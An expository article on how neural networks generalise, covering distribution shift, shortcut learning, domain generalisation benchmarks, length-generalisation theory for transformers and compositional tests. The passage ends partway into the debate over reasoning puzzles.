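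A more general objection is that fitting a distribution does not identify the mechanism that produced it. Suppose one program tosses a coin for x and copies the result to y with 90% reliability, while another tosses the coin for y and copies it to x. Both produce two heads 45% of the time, two tails 45% of the time and each mixed pair 5% of the time. A network could match these figures perfectly and still contain the wrong program. It would then be wrong about what happens when somebody sets x by hand, which affects y only in the first program. A preference for short programs would not favour either one, because they are equally long. The same problem arises with the orbits, where ellipses and gravity both account for the positions.

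Gradient descent also fails to find very short solutions to some tasks. In one such task, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among the same 50 secretly chosen positions is odd or even. The program that solves it is one line plus a list of positions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and a wrong list gives the right answer half the time, so the chance that at least one wrong list fits 200 random examples is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A search over short programs would therefore need only about 200 examples. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to overfit such tasks because even a list with 49 of the 50 positions does no better than chance. They fail the path-star task for much the same reason.

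Power and colleagues found a milder case. Their networks learned to divide x by y modulo 97 when y was odd and to subtract y from x when it was even, which takes a program with two branches. But they never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of all possible examples, and only memorised the training set. That formula is not a long program by ordinary standards. Supporters can answer that length should be measured in a language that suits neural networks, in which the cubic might be long and the two-branch rule short. So far nobody has described that language except by pointing to what networks manage to learn.

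## What happens when the data differ from the training data?

A network that relies on a collection of heuristics can perform well while new inputs come from the same source as its training data. In practice, sources change, as when a hospital buys another scanner or a company starts selling its software in another country. Researchers call this distribution shift, and inputs from the changed source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The guarantees for networks that fit their training data no longer apply, because they all assume that the training data and new inputs come from the same source.

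### Kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | The right answer for each input | Wildlife cameras at a new site photograph the same species from other angles and in other light |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | What the inputs for each answer look like | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but scans that show it look the same |
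| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Possibly everything else | Doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, so a reading of 135 changes from "normal" to "high" |

Label shift also changes what a network should predict for an individual patient. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common in scans with pneumonia as in scans without it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of having the disease. If half of all patients have pneumonia, the chance is 90%. Engineers who know the new rate can correct for this without retraining the network.

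Papers use different names for the ways data can differ from the training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in how common each answer is.

### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

No learner can succeed under every possible shift in the data. Suppose a network has learned from labelled photographs of cows and camels, and its makers also have unlimited unlabelled photographs from the place where they will use it. Two such places could have exactly the same photographs, even if people in one use the words as before and people in the other have swapped "cow" and "camel". The makers would have the same data in either case, so the network would give the same answers. Every answer that is right in one place is wrong in the other, so the network's two error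 rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

More data of the same kinds would not help. Any guarantee has to assume something about how the old source and the new one are related. Ben-David and colleagues made the assumption explicit in a bound from 2010. For a two-class problem with training source S and target T, where the network will be used, every rule h in a class H satisfies

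error in T(h) ≤ error in S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Two rules in H may disagree with each other at different rates in S and in T. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be that best shared rule. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ · d(S, T) higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

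Each term makes a different demand:

- **The source error** must be low, which an ordinary test set can check.
- **The divergence** must be small, so the two sources must look alike to the rules in H. Researchers can estimate this from unlabelled inputs.
- **The error of the best shared rule** must be low, so at least one rule has to work in both places. Checking this requires labels from the target. In the example of the swapped words, the photographs are the same in both places, but λ could be zero in one and is 100% in the other.

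Somebody with enough target labels to check λ could simply measure the network's target error and would not need the bound.

### Shortcuts

Suppose half the training pictures show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on these pictures and on new ones from the same source. It scores 5% on pictures where 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass.

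The bound is exact if H contains only the background rule and a perfect rule that uses the animal's shape. The background rule's source error is 5%. The two rules disagree on 5% of source pictures and 95% of target pictures, so half the divergence is 90%. The shape rule makes no errors in the source or the target, so λ is zero. The bound is therefore 5% + 90% + 0 = 95%, which is the background rule's actual error in the target.

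The kind of shift depends on which features the network uses. If it uses the shape rule, the change is covariate shift, because a cow on sand is still a cow. If it uses the background rule, the change is concept shift, because the probability that an image with grass shows a cow has fallen from 95% to 5%.

A large network can learn the background rule and memorise the 50 training pictures, out of 1,000, that contradict it. It then has zero training error, the same as a network that learned shapes, so minimising training error does not necessarily favour the shape rule.

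In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified similar images easily, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image, could not have learned the location shortcut, so a network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn.

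Their review, now six years old, collects similar failures in realistic settings. Networks misclassified cows on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Standard image networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A language model that seemed to reason did no better than chance once researchers removed superficial cues from the test.

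The review's medical example is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then use how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

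As a hypothetical example, suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 30% of those from A and 2% of those from B. A rule that scores every scan from A above every scan from B uses no information about the lungs. Yet given one random scan with pneumonia and one without, it ranks the scan with pneumonia higher 76% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. At a third hospital, where every scan gets the same score, the figure falls to 50%.

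### New photographs for an old test

Shortcuts that reverse are an extreme case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about the mildest shift possible. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they drew photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

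Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new test images for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on new ones for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 photographs, so chance variation in which ones were sampled could explain only about one point of the drop.

The newer networks generally lost less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If researchers had spent a decade tuning their networks to the old test photographs, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. A small, unintended difference in how people selected the photographs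 had lowered accuracy by as much as about five years of progress on the benchmark had raised it.

### Accuracy on the line

Models' accuracy rankings often stay stable when the data shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy after it. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on the new ImageNet photographs, and for 98.4% between 162 satellite image classifiers trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018.

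Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as deep networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it. Accuracy after the shift was predictable but usually well below accuracy before it.

Bounds like Ben-David's do not predict this pattern. They limit how far the two accuracies can differ, so they give a precise prediction only when the accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues instead proposed a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together, changes their spread and pushes them in a random direction. If the clouds' centres move to 70% of their original distance and the spread stays the same, a linear classifier with 84% accuracy drops to about 76%, and one with 98% drops to about 92%. The random push has little effect,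 because in so many dimensions it almost never lines up with the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes.

The line can fail when that last assumption does not hold. Reversing a shortcut shifts the data along the very feature that the models learned to use in training.

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. Tumour-recognition models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. The fit was also poor when they added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but much better when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

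When models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, engineers can estimate accuracy after a shift without labels, from how often pairs of models agree on the new inputs. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this works almost perfectly without shortcuts, but overestimates accuracy when shortcuts are present. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. There is no reason to expect a method that works on every shift, because unlabelled data cannot show whether the right answers have changed.

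### Groups hidden in an average

Even before 2025, evidence was accumulating against taking accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, as many researchers did. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 were less accurate, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found the same kind of reversal in real data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identified one cause. When the training data contained both a shortcut and enough wrong labels, models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. In its satellite experiment, the reversal disappeared if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Overfitting that only slightly reduces accuracy on data from the original source can therefore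 reduce it much more on data from another source.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that the relation between accuracy before and after a shift can reverse on a large share of the test data. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a group of test images on which the relation reversed, and found one with 55,000 of the 71,433 images (77%), where the correlation was −0.60.

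It may be hard to see how most of the images can show one trend while the total shows the opposite. Imagine two models:

| | 77% of patients | Other 23% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 73% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% | 78% |

Model B is slightly worse for more than three quarters of the patients, but it is better on average because it is much better for the rest.

A search through so many images could find a reversal by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on other models. The correlation stayed strongly positive for random groups of images and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal weakened but did not vanish when the two sets of models had different designs.

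The group made up about half the test set for detecting toxic comments, a quarter for identifying wildlife and 6% for recognising objects in sketches. A program picked the images, so a group might not match any category that a doctor would recognise. In the X-ray data, however, the better models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a January 2026 news article from MIT LIDS, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. This claim is stronger than a correlation of −0.60, which describes a tendency across models and allows many exceptions. Even so, a hospital that picks the model with the best average may be picking a poor one for most of its patients.

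### Changing the training objective

If ordinary training leads networks to shortcuts, an obvious remedy is to add a term to the loss. Researchers in "domain generalisation" train networks on data from several sources, called domains or environments, hoping the networks will learn rules that also hold in a new one. A standard test, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth.

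Some methods try to reduce the divergence between domains. CORAL, for example, trains a network to give its internal features the same mean and covariance in every training domain. Matching features can't ensure that a single rule works well in every domain. If a network represented camels from a new domain exactly as it represented cows from the training domains, its features would not differ between the domains, but it would misclassify every such camel.

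Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that have the same relation to the answer everywhere. Let φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the final classifier, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. In its practical form, IRM roughly minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ, w) + c · ‖slope of Rₑ with respect to w‖² ]

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The slope in an environment is zero when no small change to the classifier would lower the loss there. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same classifier is the best available in every environment.

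Suppose the background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 95% of pictures from one country and 80% from another. If equally many pictures come from each, the background is right 87.5% of the time overall, so using it helps reduce the ordinary training loss. But the best probability for "cow" given grass is 95% in the first country and 80% in the second, and no single classifier can give both. Shape has the same relation to the answer in each country, so using it adds no penalty.

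This requires the shortcut to differ between environments. If the figure were 95% in both countries, the penalty would not favour shape over background. Memorisation also weakens the penalty. If a network fits every training picture with almost no loss, its slope is near zero in every environment, so the penalty is also near zero, whatever rule the network uses.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods, including IRM, CORAL and plain loss minimisation, on seven image collections under the same conditions. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. When carefully implemented, plain loss minimisation achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on all seven collections.

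Plain loss minimisation even beat the best published results of specialised methods, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on a collection of household and office objects. Part of that lead may come from network size, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS, so the comparison under equal conditions is more informative. They also found that many papers did not explain how their settings were chosen. This matters because data from the new domain are by definition unavailable for tuning, and tuning on the test domain would inflate the results.

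*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties give disappointing results because they may raise the error on the training domains by more than they reduce the gap between that error and the error on new domains.

Later work has changed this conclusion only a little. Yu and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over plain loss minimisation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% on PACS for plain loss minimisation, 81.1% for IRM, and between 85% and 87% for several newer methods. These gains are modest, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had got 85.7% on PACS with the plain method, and two careful implementations of the baseline therefore differ by almost as much as the newer methods gain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain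 Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still show large gaps on natural ones.

Methods do better when they target a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, a test with pictures of land birds and water birds, the background usually matches the bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gets only 57.3% on the worst group of pictures. Rebalancing the training data with labels for each group raises this to 85.8%. Kumar reached 80.8% without such labels. A fully trained network fits both typical pictures and exceptions, so the loss no longer separates them. But it fits typical pictures with a shared rule and memorises exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions change more easily. Kumar therefore altered all the training pictures in the same way, treated those whose predicted label flipped as probable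 exceptions, and gave them more weight in a new round of training.

Even known shortcuts are hard to remove when exceptions are very rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the corrected models' scores on validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, considerably overestimated their test results. If a group has only two validation examples, an extensive search over settings may well find a model that gets both right by chance.

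### Does web-scale training solve the problem?

Large models now learn from much of the public web, which includes cows on beaches as well as on grass. Broad pretraining raises accuracy on data that differ from the training data. It improved BiT's score on ObjectNet, a set of unusual photographs, but that score was still 34 points below BiT's score on ordinary ImageNet.

It is less clear that pretraining narrows the gap for a given level of ordinary accuracy. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet did better both before and after a shift. With satellite images and CIFAR-10, they moved further along the same line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. With photographs from wildlife cameras, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helped with the wildlife photographs, whereas satellite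 images are always taken from directly above.

More data from a biased source would not remove the bias. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* cites research that attributes the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to the make-up of its training data rather than its quantity. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen likewise criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

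Good results may also occur because the test data are no longer new to the model. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried vision-language models like CLIP on the images they had selected, the reversal disappeared, with correlations ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models had no special training on either set of images, so neither set was more familiar. Alternatively, the models may have seen both sets, since many of these collections are public. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds that the standard tests are too easy for CLIP, "possibly due to pre-training data contamination", and proposes a wider range of test domains.

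High scores on public test sets and a disappearing gap could both come from learning more general features or from training on images that resemble the test images. Better evidence would come from models whose makers had removed all such images from the training data, or from test data created after training ended. Until then, the scores cannot show how much of the improvement comes from learning more general features.

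These models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a benchmark of shortcuts in large vision-language models, starting from questions that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its time, got wrong. Finally, it used altered versions of the examples to check that the suspected feature had caused the errors.

The term "out-of-distribution" needs a new definition for a model trained in several stages on partly undisclosed data. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose judging whether an input is out-of-distribution separately for each training stage. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the data later used to train the model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it has probably misunderstood the request rather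 than lacked the knowledge to fulfil it.

Some inputs are not covered by any stage of training. Wang and colleagues give the examples of private documents and events after training ended. Adjusting the weights cannot supply these facts unless somebody provides them, so they argue for systems that detect such gaps and consult outside sources. They concede that their formal result, that a model with outside resources can handle more inputs than one without, is true by design. Consulting outside sources is sensible when facts are missing, but it offers less protection against shortcuts. A model that recognises the hospital a scan came from instead of the disease may give no sign that anything is missing, and access to a medical library would not change how it interprets the scan.

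## Can networks handle longer or newly combined problems?

Addition is easier to study than medical diagnosis because its rule is known. Nobody can write down the rule that connects the pixels of an X-ray to a diagnosis, so when a network fails at a new hospital, it is hard to say exactly what it missed. If a network has learned to add numbers of up to 15 digits, researchers can test it on 20-digit numbers, using a program to generate as many problems as they want, with no doubt about the right answers. They can also check that the network has mastered every part of a problem before testing the whole. If a network knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean but fails on "jump twice", a lack of facts about the world doesn't explain the failure.

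### Learning to jump

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni introduced an artificial language called SCAN and tested recurrent networks on it. Each SCAN command has one correct translation into actions. For example, "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. What the test measures depends on which commands the researchers leave out of training. They can leave out a random selection, all the commands with long action sequences, or every command that combines "jump" with other words. In the last case, the network sees "jump" on its own and other verbs in many combinations during training, and must then translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

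Recurrent networks averaged 100% on the random test but only 12.5% on a test that required them to work out a systematic rule, according to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). They also did very badly on longer action sequences. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure on new verbs to the networks' internal representations of them, which did not resemble those of known verbs. A network that generalised by similarity therefore had no basis for treating a new verb like a known one. The training loss did not reward making the representations similar, because a network can get "jump" right when the word appears alone, however it represents it.

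*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Success on SCAN can also be misleading. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

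In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni later changed the training instead of the network. They trained a model made from standard transformer components on many small tasks, each with a few study examples in the input. Memorising the words of one task does not help with the next, so this training favours a general skill of combining words. The model's error rate fell below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on similar tests from COGS, in which the model must produce the logical form of a sentence. These tests used new words and new combinations of words, but no new sentence structures. The result shows that transformers can learn to combine known parts when training is designed to teach this, but it does not show whether ordinary training is enough.

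### Short programs and longer inputs

Making a network bigger does not reliably help it solve longer problems. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

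The leading explanation uses RASP, a programming language whose instructions imitate a transformer's operations. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers work on inputs longer than those in training if a short program in a version of RASP solves the task at every length. Intuitively, training tends to find simple solutions, and one short program for all lengths is simpler than a different method for each.

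A later version, C-RASP, moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a C-RASP program counts both and compares the totals, which works for strings of any length. It can also check brackets of one kind, by making sure that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. But no C-RASP program can tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, because the language cannot take remainders.

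Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner, which picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. If a C-RASP program solves the task, this learner gets every length right once its training inputs are long enough. The theorem does not say how long that is. Yang and colleagues proved that no general formula can say it, even for programs with only two layers:

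1. Counting programs can check whole-number arithmetic. For x · y = z, the program accepts only strings in a certain pattern, which forces the number of z's to equal the number of x's times the number of y's.
2. For any equation built from additions and multiplications, there is therefore a program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a whole-number solution, and accepts none if it has no solution.
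3. Suppose a formula gave, for each program size, a length by which any two different programs must have disagreed on some string. Somebody could then compare the equation's program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, and find out whether the equation has a solution.
4. Matiyasevich proved that no procedure can settle this for every equation, so no such formula exists.

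The proof rules out a universal guarantee, in which engineers would calculate a sufficient training length from the model's size alone, but it does not rule out guarantees for particular tasks. For the question about a's and b's, for example, an earlier result shows that fairly short strings are enough if the learner is limited to one-layer programs.

Real computers also round their numbers. Yang and colleagues show that if a transformer rounds at every step, including inside attention, training on strings up to a length exponential in the transformer's size is sufficient for generalising to longer strings, and in the worst case necessary. For example, a transformer with 16 bits of precision can detect whether a string has at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 a's. On every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, it gives the same answer as a transformer that always outputs no, so training data limited to those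 strings cannot distinguish the two.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how engineers should divide a training budget between more strings and longer ones. For transformers that round at every step, they prove a bound of this form:

error on long strings ≤ constant / (N · a(K))

N is the number of random training strings, and K is their maximum length. The constant depends on the sizes of the network and of a smaller transformer that solves the task. To define a(K), the proof represents any difference between the learned and correct behaviour as a machine that moves through at most C stages and never goes back. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter moves the machine forward with probability at least 1/s. a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s.

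With two letters and C = 10, strings of length 10 give a(K) = 1/1,024, but strings of length 20 give 0.59. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Further length helps little because a(K) cannot exceed 1.

Transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent showed a similar trade-off. One task was to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared in a string. Training on fewer but longer strings often gave better accuracy than training on many short ones when the test strings were five times longer than those in training. But the bound's constants are too large to predict actual error rates, and the theorem assumes an idealised learner and a network without position information.

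### Predictions against trained transformers

C-RASP is one of several theories about which tasks transformers find easy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven of them on the same tasks. Each theory replaces the transformer with something simpler to analyse, such as a shallow logic circuit or a group of computers passing messages. The theories disagree because these simpler systems can compute different things. In some, for example, attention can look at only one earlier position at a time, which makes counting impossible.

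The team ran three lines of experiment, with n standing for the size of the input:

- **Learning at the training length.** They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch at each size from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples.
- **Extension to longer inputs.** They trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of representing position, 27 combinations in all.
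- **Pretrained language models.** They gave five existing models a description of each task and three solved examples, with inputs up to size 128. In the main test the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as easy if the best run or model reached 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Selected results:

| Task | Learned at training length | Extended to longer inputs | Solved by a language model |
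|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are most of the bits 1? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (parity) | No | No | No |
| Add two binary numbers | No | No | No |
| Find the last occurrence of a token and return what followed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the same twice in a row | No | No | No |
| Track brackets of one kind, at most four deep | Yes | No | No |
| Track brackets of one kind, any depth | No | Yes | No |
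| Does a graph contain a given link? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a path connect two nodes? | No | No | No |

C-RASP's predictions matched the results best. They were right on 16 of 19 tasks at the training length, 13 of 16 for longer inputs and 12 of 17 for language models. Two of the most generous theories were right on 10, 8 and 4. But most tasks were hard, which favours theories that predict difficulty. Calling every task hard would have been right on 11, 10 and 15, and for language models that beats all seven theories.

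The individual mistakes are more informative, because each comes from leaving out something that real attention can do. C-RASP wrongly predicts that a transformer can't learn to find a token and return what followed it, because attention in C-RASP averages over positions instead of searching for matching content. Theories that restrict attention to one position wrongly predict that transformers fail on the majority question.

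A theory can correctly predict that a network will fail but give the wrong reason. Several theories say that transformers cannot compute parity on long inputs. But the trained networks got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right even on eight-bit inputs, which have 256 possible values. A network is large enough to store 256 answers, so training must have failed to find a solution that existed. Training also mattered in a graph task, where the networks learned to detect links when the researchers gave them feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer.

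The bracket results also depend on the network's design. Only one of the 27 combinations generalised to length 256 on brackets of unlimited depth, and it did so in only one of five runs. That network had no explicit position information, whereas the networks in the first experiment did. No way of representing position worked on every task.

The language models failed mostly when they answered without writing out their reasoning. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason first, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were binary addition, one retrieval task and brackets, where they suspect that an unusual answer format caused the failure. Writing out its reasoning lets a model use more steps on a larger problem.

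### When is a combination new?

Experiments on new combinations have given very inconsistent results. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the inconsistency to the tests. The researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of up to six functions to strings of letters. "Direct" models learned only from the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned from each function's output.

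Direct models often did well on unseen sequences of functions such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. But different sequences can produce the same output. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, a program can extract the vowels before or after finding that letter, so a model that learned one order has in effect been trained on the other.

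The team therefore repeated the test with six random lookup tables, where no two sequences had the same overall effect. Direct models got none of the unseen sequences right, even with only two functions. Step-by-step models still scored close to 100% on new sequences of the same length. With the ordinary functions, direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when every one did.

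Accuracy also fell steadily as each function's positions at test time became less like its positions in training. This happened in step-by-step models too, which helps to explain why their results on shorter and longer sequences varied so much.

Llama 3 8B, a larger pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar effect when fine-tuned to predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially on tasks for which the training data included other programs that did the same thing, but only slightly on tasks for which it had none. This test was less tightly controlled, because real programs differ in more ways than the order of their steps.

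Writing out the intermediate steps can reduce the number of training tasks a network needs to handle new combinations. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with T steps, each taken from D possible operations. Ten operations and five steps give 100,000 possible tasks, but in their theory the number of training tasks needed grows only roughly in proportion to D. Their transformers generalised in this way when computing the parity of the bits at a few secret positions, using worked steps and examples in the input.

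*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that standard networks, without special designs, came to handle new combinations as the network and the data grew, provided training covered the range of tasks well enough. That condition fits the findings on unfamiliar positions. It also means a larger network may not improve if it is trained on the same narrow set of combinations.

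*Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) shows how badly standard networks can perform when their training data is narrow. Its picture puzzles follow the style of ARC, a collection of visual reasoning problems. In one set, the network had to move an object left or up. Two shapes, two colours and two movements gave eight combinations, four of which appeared in training. The hardest test combined shape, colour and movement in the way furthest from the training combinations.

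A transformer got about 40% of pictures exactly right on the easier new combinations. On the hardest one, it and two other standard designs got none right. A network built to move whole rows and columns of pixels scored 100% on both, but failed when it had to rotate the object. The researchers conclude that its success came from its design and not from any reusable representation of an object or a movement.

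This is a good argument against calling a network compositional on the basis of one high score, but it is weaker evidence about what networks can learn. One movement occurred in only one of the four training combinations, so the network saw it with one shape and one colour. The training loss did not favour "move the object left" over a rule for that object alone.

Per-token accuracy can also hide an almost complete failure to solve whole problems. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested models on unseen pairs of learned transformations in one-dimensional ARC puzzles. The better model got 75.5% of individual tokens right but only 1% of full answers.

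### Do small errors add up?

The criticism that small errors add up over a long answer also applies to problems with many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that errors are independent and never corrected.

Changing these assumptions can raise or lower the result a great deal:

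| 100 steps, with these assumptions | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| 99% accuracy, independent errors, no repair | 37% |
| Accuracy falls steadily from 99% to 95% | 5% |
| The model fails every step of 1% of problems and no step of the rest | 99% |
| A check catches 90% of errors and the model tries again | 90% |
| The model takes a majority vote of three independent attempts at each step | 97% |

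The experiments on length suggest that accuracy may well fall as a problem gets longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also found that models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. This makes it harder to recover from a mistake, but it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run, which contains no earlier mistakes.

Checking helps most when it is easier than solving the problem. A program can test a proposed move in a puzzle instantly, but nobody can easily check an early assumption in a business plan. Voting among several attempts works only if they go wrong in different ways. If a model has learned the wrong rule, three attempts will probably agree on the same wrong answer.

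### The dispute over reasoning puzzles

Researchers argued about long problems most publicly in 2025, after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models trained to reason at length before answering, using puzzles whose size they could increase. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

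Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain problem size. As problems neared that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help much. The Apple team saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

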